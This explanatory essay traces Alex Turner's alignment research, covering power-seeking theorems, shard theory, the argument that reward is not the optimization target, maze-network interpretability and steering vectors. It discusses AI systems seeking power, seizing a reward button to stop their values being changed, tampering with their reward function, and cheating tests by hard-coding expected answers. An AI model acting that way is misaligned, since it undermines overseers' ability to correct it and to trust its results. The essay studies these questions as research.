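By October 2024, Turner looked back on the work more fondly. He wrote that AI had developed differently from how he imagined in 2018–2021. He had expected AGI to take longer, with real-world robots and agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulated games along the way. Instead, AI had learned language and, with it, a broad range of human concepts. His old worry about a robot that breaks vases to clean the floor faster now seemed "quaint" to him. A robot run by a language model would understand that its owner didn't want broken vases, though it might still break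 one by misjudging its own movements.

AUP would do little to prevent that kind of clumsiness. The agent calculates the penalty from its own estimates of how each action will affect its abilities, so a robot that doesn't foresee the vase falling won't expect a penalty for it.

Turner concluded that the work had "not yet mattered for AGI". He thought AUP might one day help train agents to check with people before taking high-impact actions, though he added that perhaps agents would do this if a user just asked.

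### Living by narratives

In 2018 Turner saw himself as an earnest "upstart alignment researcher" who was learning a lot and making friends. Then he hurt his hands and couldn't type. He also felt that he had fallen off "the sunlit path" and that nothing would now go as it should, though he admits he is exaggerating slightly. He compares this story about himself to the one people tell when they say they are "just not a math person". They may not know much math or enjoy it, and they may not see how to change that, but the story gives them another reason not to try. He advises treating every moment as a chance to act differently, and closely watching any story one does use.

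Several commenters on *Looking back on my alignment PhD* doubted that anyone can live without such stories. They argued that a narrative is the mind's model of itself, and that people need one to make decisions. Their best example was a person who believed they were spontaneous and hated planning, but suffered unexplained anxiety. By paying attention to what made them feel good, this person discovered that they loved detailed plans. They started scheduling their life, and the anxiety went away. They had replaced a false story with a truer one. Someone who decides to have no narratives may only adopt a new one, "I don't have narratives", and stop noticing the rest. One commenter half expected Turner to write a post in five years admitting this.

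The main opponent replied that people update a model when the facts change, whereas a narrative sets out how they should act and leads them to dismiss evidence against it. People can have beliefs, desires and plans without a narrative. A hungry person who knows that rocks fall can plan to drop one on a nut without any story about what kind of person does that. People can also decide in advance what evidence would make them abandon a plan, so they don't have to ignore bad news to keep going.

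The opponent was right that a self-image doesn't have to resist evidence, but the planner's case shows how hard it can be to notice one that does. Turner said a similar worry had occurred to him several times, but he wasn't very concerned about relying less on narratives. He doesn't have to settle the matter in the case of his injury. "I can't type at the moment" described him accurately, and he could plan around it, but what he added to it did the harm.

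### Two habits

The first habit Turner recommends is keeping observations separate from inferences. When people speak, he mentally marks each claim as one or the other. For example, he counts it as an observation that people often say they fear death, but as an inference that this fear is "hard-wired". In the argument over narratives, he complained that an article stated as fact that visualizing things is part of the brain's "native architecture", without marking the claim as an inference or giving the evidence that ruled out other explanations.

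The line between observation and inference isn't perfectly sharp, since even "people often say" generalizes from particular conversations, but separating the two is useful for judging an alignment proposal. With AUP, the observation is that an agent protecting one random goal caused fewer side effects in SafeLife than an ordinary agent. The inference is that a similar penalty would keep an advanced AI correctable. Drawing that inference requires assuming that the penalty still works on a far more capable system in a far larger world, and that designers will keep it switched on.

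His other habit is to ask for concrete examples. If a friend complains of being terrible at dating because they are shy, Turner would ask for a particular occasion, since telling them they're fun to be around does little good. The friend might remember meeting a girl named Alice at a party, running out of things to say, and finding an excuse to leave. They can then work out why the conversation stopped, and perhaps practice with a few mock conversations.

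He tries to hold himself to the same standard. In a Discord chat, he was explaining how different parts of a mind might bargain with one another, and tried to apply this to a simple value such as "don't steal". He couldn't, and told the others that this meant he didn't really know what he was talking about.

When people say their alignment method will "faithfully reproduce human judgments", Turner asks them to name the benefit they want and explain how faithful reproduction would bring it about. Suppose a company trains an AI to copy the decisions of its code reviewers, and someone submits a change with a flaw that those reviewers would miss. A faithful copy would approve the change. The method has worked if the company wanted faster reviews, but if it wanted to catch dangerous flaws that people overlook, it needs something other than a faithful copy.

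Concreteness can also lead back to comfortable problems. When a reader asked what Turner does when he gets stuck, he suggested replacing a general question, such as why agents seek power, with specific cases, such as a few small Markov decision processes drawn on a whiteboard, and asking what smart agents would do in them for most goals. This is close to how he began the power-seeking research he later wished he had dropped sooner. Working with small cases gave him a question he could answer, but he needed something like Filan's diagram to judge whether it was the right question.

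## From power-seeking theorems to shard theory, and how the verdicts held up

### Why neuroscientists don't wirehead

Wireheading means taking control of one's own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. A neuroscientist could try it by electrically stimulating her own brain's reward centers. Turner writes in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* that Quintin Pope's theory of early 2022 grew from asking why neuroscientists don't do this.

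Evolution can't have selected against the temptation directly, because people's ancestors had no electrodes. It might have given people an aversion to mind-altering drugs and masturbation, which their ancestors did have and which are somewhat similar. But Pope doubted that such an aversion would carry over to something as different as electrodes, on which it had never been tested. If people have a safeguard that works this well in new situations, AI researchers would like to copy it.

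Pope and Turner concluded that people need no special safeguard. By the time a neuroscientist learns how reward works, she already cares about her children and her dog. She foresees that she would neglect them after the operation, so she decides against it. Turner grants that some people care strongly about reward for its own sake, but he thinks this is usually a weaker motive.

Shard theory extends this answer to trained minds in general. Daniel Filan, introducing Pope on AXRP in 2023, described it as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Turner later summed it up in three claims:

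1. A trained network makes decisions using concepts it has learned, such as whether a sentence is about cars.
2. Training ties influences on behavior to these concepts, so each influence is active in some situations and quiet in others. These influences are the shards.
3. What the network does is the combined result of the shards active at that moment.

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates this with a person whose friend Bill laughs at their joke and smiles. Seeing the smile triggers reward in the person's brain, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend the evening with Bill. After many evenings like this, the person has a friendship shard. It formed mostly while Bill was in sight, so it is most active when he is. If Bill asks in person for help moving house, the shard may outweigh the wish to rest, but if he asks by text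 message, the wish to rest may be stronger. In neither case does the person work out which choice best serves a single lifelong goal.

Turner already distrusted maximizers, as he had told AXRP in 2021. An agent made of shards seemed to him to leave more room for error, because even an imperfect mixture would give human welfare some weight. That is hopeful, but some weight may not be enough, since an agent with no hostility toward people could still harm them while pursuing goals it weighs more heavily.

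### What reward does in training

In the essay of July 1, 2022, Turner regretted his choice of topics, but he didn't say that the theorems had been built on a mistake. He mentioned in a footnote that he was preparing posts to introduce Pope's theory. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) began their series *Shard Theory* on July 14. Turner didn't publish his technical objection until July 25, in the series essay "Reward is not the optimization target".

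The essay is about policy-gradient methods, a family of learning algorithms that includes PPO, the one used in SafeLife. In the simplest of them, the algorithm changes the network's weights θ after each action by

> change in θ = α × reward × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction that makes action *a* more likely in situation *s*, and α is a fixed learning rate. The reward therefore only decides how far to move. (PPO uses how much better the action turned out than expected, which doesn't affect the argument.)

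Suppose a cleaning robot picks up the trash it sees half the time, and a single weight controls this probability through the S-shaped logistic curve. With α at 0.1 and a reward of 10, the weight rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability rises to about 62%. A reward of 1 would raise it to about 51%. The robot keeps picking up trash after training ends and the rewards stop.

This calculation strengthens whatever the network was computing when the robot acted, which was probably about recognizing trash and reaching for it. Nothing in the calculation makes the robot want reward. Suppose a person delivers the reward by pressing a button, and the robot eventually learns what the button does. Many people expected a clever robot to seize the button. Turner replied that a robot that cares about trash would decide against this, as the neuroscientist does. It would foresee that pressing the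 button would train it to press the button, and the trash would stay on the floor.

Turner answered the obvious objection, that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, agents that get reward also reach red objects, and selection alone doesn't determine which of the two they will care about. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

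Textbook proofs that certain algorithms end up with reward-maximizing behavior assume conditions that real agents don't meet. For example, they assume the agent tries everything, but an agent that tried every action even once in the real world would soon destroy itself.

The essay argues from the update rule alone that wanting reward isn't part of the definition of a trained agent. It also predicts that trained agents won't in fact come to care mainly about reward. Even if that prediction is right, the agent may not be safe. Pope pointed out that the robot might still want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values, in which case it would be seeking power to protect its goal of dealing with trash.

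### What is left of the theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* supports a forecast about a trained AI only if we assume that training on a reward function produces an agent that pursues that function. Turner rejects this assumption in his essay. The proofs are still valid, and staying switched on still helps with most goals, including putting trash away.

The theorems can also be read as applying to whatever goals an AI ends up with, however it got them. The essay's criticism doesn't refute this reading, but it doesn't let the theorems predict what a trained AI will do either, because training doesn't choose goals by shuffling values among outcomes.

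Turner made a similar point in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), quoting work by Pope and Nora Belrose. They criticized the argument that AIs will probably scheme against people because more goals lead to scheming than to honest behavior. They compared it to an argument about a network learning to add four-digit numbers (0 to 9,999), which form 100 million pairs. Of all the functions that give the right answers on the training examples, almost none do well on the remaining pairs, so by counting alone the network should fail. In practice, networks learn to add. Training is much more likely to produce some functions than others, and the counting argument ignores this.

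The same applies to the earlier example in which 18 of 24 ways to assign rewards favored the hub over shutdown. Turner acknowledged the resemblance in a footnote, calling himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and citing both of his power-seeking papers. He wrote that thinking of reinforcement learning as a way to make reward maximizers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into those theorems.

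In October 2024, Turner was happy and proud when he looked back on his 281 theorems, and he thought the definitions captured something meaningful. But he also thought the papers showed the "brash, loud confusion" of LessWrong around 2018, because they treated reward as the agent's goal without defending that assumption. He sometimes fantasized about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* so that it would stop giving people the idea that optimal policies are a practical guide to what training will produce. Since the paper's proofs are correct, a prominent note on what they don't show would do more good than a retraction.

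The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reached a similar verdict with a different argument. He argues that the case for AI catastrophe requires that AIs would pursue power even if this permanently disempowered humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful. Money is useful for many of his own goals, he notes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the rule of law. This resembles shard theory's picture of many values influencing a decision at once, though he doesn't rely on that theory.

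In his cleverest objection, he takes the hub with three end states and replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", ten harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave. If it cares about the long run, it goes wherever the best of the thirteen outcomes lies, so Dreamland is optimal for 10/13, or about 77%, of the ways to assign rewards. By the theorems' reasoning, designers could therefore make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If that sounds absurd because any sensible agent would see the ten states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents would do.

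A defender could answer that a working robot, unlike a sheep-counting one, can bring about many outcomes that people and machines have reasons to care about. I think that is true of most useful goals, but it is a claim about goals that the theorems don't prove.

Other recent work still relies on the power-seeking theorems. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) cites both papers as formal support for the concern that capable AIs will seek power, and suggests that the incentive "can arise generically". It mentions that the results hold only under certain conditions, but the condition that matters most for a forecast is that the agent is optimal for a given reward. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more careful. It looks for a "kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence that is more general than the theorems, and concludes that instrumental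 convergence is more likely to predict what AIs do if they have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. It doesn't try to defend the whole argument for catastrophe.

### Planning agents and language models

Turner's argument about reward also met strong resistance. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* dismissed as nonsense Nick Bostrom's claim that reinforcement learning typically creates systems that seek to maximize reward. One commenter called the post "deeply confused" and replied that Bostrom meant systems that keep learning as they act and pursue long-term consequences, which are very unlike a chatbot trained on human ratings. The commenter also argued that if an AI would be dangerous when training worked perfectly, hoping that flaws in training will make it safe is like hoping a rocket will reach the moon because the equations left out some errors.

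The rocket comparison is a good argument against taking "it won't want reward" to mean "it will want what we want". Turner had said in the post that he wasn't arguing that alignment is easy.

A more technical objection concerns agents that plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts an argument by the writer known as gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. In the comments on Turner's post, a critic, apparently gwern, gave the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, which searches through possible moves and uses a network to judge the resulting positions. The network may have learned to overvalue capturing pieces, but given enough search, the program would look ahead to the end of the game, find out which captures lose, and avoid them. The search therefore corrects the network's errors and pushes toward the real reward.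 The critic mocked Turner for treating planning as an annoying exception when any advanced AI would surely plan.

Turner replied that learning to judge positions and then searching with those judgments doesn't make reward the whole system's goal. He would agree if the system's performance came mostly from searching on the reward itself, but he thought it didn't.

The critic is right about what happens with unlimited search, and Turner acknowledges this limit in a note restricting the 2022 essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. But the chess example can't resolve the disagreement. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. AlphaZero never faces that choice, because its search covers only the board, where winning and reward are the same thing. An AI that plans in the real world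 could also consider tampering with its reward signal.

Another problem is that language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner had argued that an agent early in training doesn't know about reward, so training can't strengthen thoughts about it until other values are already in place. By 2025 he had given up this argument and considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022.

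He still held to the main prediction. Models often cheat, for instance by writing code that returns the expected answers to a test without solving the problem, but he regards this as finding an unintended way to do the task, not as wanting the reward number itself. By his account, when Anthropic gradually trained a model toward tampering with its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. That is decent evidence about tampering, but it doesn't show what the model wanted the rest of the time, and Turner concedes that nobody has a reliable way to test this. He says he would be proved wrong by an ordinarily trained system that tries to influence its reward signal and chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time, across varied situations.

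Shard theory has also had critics. *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares it with research on human learning and finds that its emphasis on context fits Pavlovian conditioning. It also finds that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less tied to the situations in which people learned them. For example, someone who reads a book about factory farming may stop eating meat everywhere, including in restaurants where eating it has always been rewarding. A shard theorist can say that a shard for kindness to animals spread to food, but needs to explain why it spread that far when Bill's friend's loyalty didn't hold over text message. I know of no published answer from Pope or Turner to this criticism.

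### From arguments to experiments

In his 2024 reflections, Turner judged shard theory "broadly correct" but badly explained. He wished he had called it a "frame" instead of a theory and had set out his claims as a list of propositions, which would have been easier to criticize. He also admitted that shard theory fits chatbots less naturally than agents, since it isn't obvious what a chatbot's shards are.

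Turner switched to experiments at the end of 2022 because AI was moving fast, he wanted to make a concrete difference, and he was tired of arguing with people on LessWrong. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had also persuaded him that such arguments achieve little. Turner remembers Critch advising him to do something others don't know how to do, and to explain the theory when they ask how.

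The first subject was a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, 2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two.

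They tried to predict the choice from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the decision point to the cheese in a straight line, and from the decision point to the cheese along the corridors. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped even after they accounted for the walking distance, which is the best evidence here for shard theory. If an agent simply discounted distant rewards, only the walking distance would affect its choice, even when the cheese was just across a wall. This network seems to be drawn to cheese it "sees" nearby, much as the friendship shard responds to Bill in person.

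They then looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels at a layer about halfway through tracked where the cheese was. Each channel is a grid of activations. When they replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network toward the matching part of the maze.

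The control was only partial. It was hard to steer the network to some places, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The team had also picked a network already known to pursue the wrong goal at times. The experiment shows that one small network has more than one goal and that its goals depend on context, as Turner had expected. It can't show that large language models are built the same way.

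The maze work also led Turner to steering vectors. He subtracted the network's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese, and found that taking this difference away made the agent ignore the cheese. After seeing it work in a few mazes, he wrote down a 60% chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models. He and his colleagues soon tried it on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019:

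> steered activations = original activations + c × (activations on "Love" − activations on "Hate")

Here *c* sets the strength. The model's text became more loving, with no retraining. Dozens of papers followed, so the bet was right as a forecast about research, but the method is not fully dependable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested seven ways of writing the prompts used to make the vectors. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied widely from one input to the next and was often the opposite of the one intended.

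At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried to use a steering vector to make Gemini more truthful. Turner reasoned from shard theory that the model had a truthful mode that wasn't always strongly active, and that a vector might strengthen it. They trained the vector on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised the score by about 16 percentage points, while putting the same questions in the prompt raised it only from 74.6% to 78.8%.

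Then Google updated Gemini. The vector still raised the score from 75% to 92.6%, but examples in the prompt and ordinary fine-tuning now each reached 95%. An apparent improvement on a second test came from a labeling error that had swapped the right and wrong answers. The researchers ended the project, and Turner reported the failure in January 2025.

He counted it as slight evidence against shard theory and against his understanding of how models work. "Slight" seems right, because the vector worked about as well as before, but the model had become much better at learning from examples. Examples in a prompt might also activate a truthful shard. But if shard theory can accommodate either result this easily, it didn't predict much about Gemini.

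Turner's account of the failure also shows some progress on the old mistakes. He noticed he was straining to explain the results away, asked himself what hurt most, and realized it was losing a bet. He then made himself say that he had been wrong to be excited about this line of research and that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had been more right than he was. He wrote that the rest was easier after that.

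### Turner's outlook since 2022

*Looking back on my alignment PhD* ended with Turner "relatively optimistic" about alignment, only weeks after his dissertation had put the chance of extinction at about 70% if the field didn't change course. In a talk written for a 2025 reunion at Grinnell College, where he had been an undergraduate, his gut feeling was that the risk was at least 10%. He no longer thought it was hard, as a matter of computer science, to get an AI to prioritize the goals its makers intended. He worried more about companies racing each other and about what authoritarian governments would do with the technology. He has largely stayed optimistic about the technical problem, but by the time he left Google DeepMind in 2026 he had lost much of his trust in the people and companies working on it. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* says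 he left in June over concerns similar to the Anthropic researcher's, but his own essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026), is mostly about his attempt to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. It argues that powerful people and institutions broke their ethical promises under pressure.
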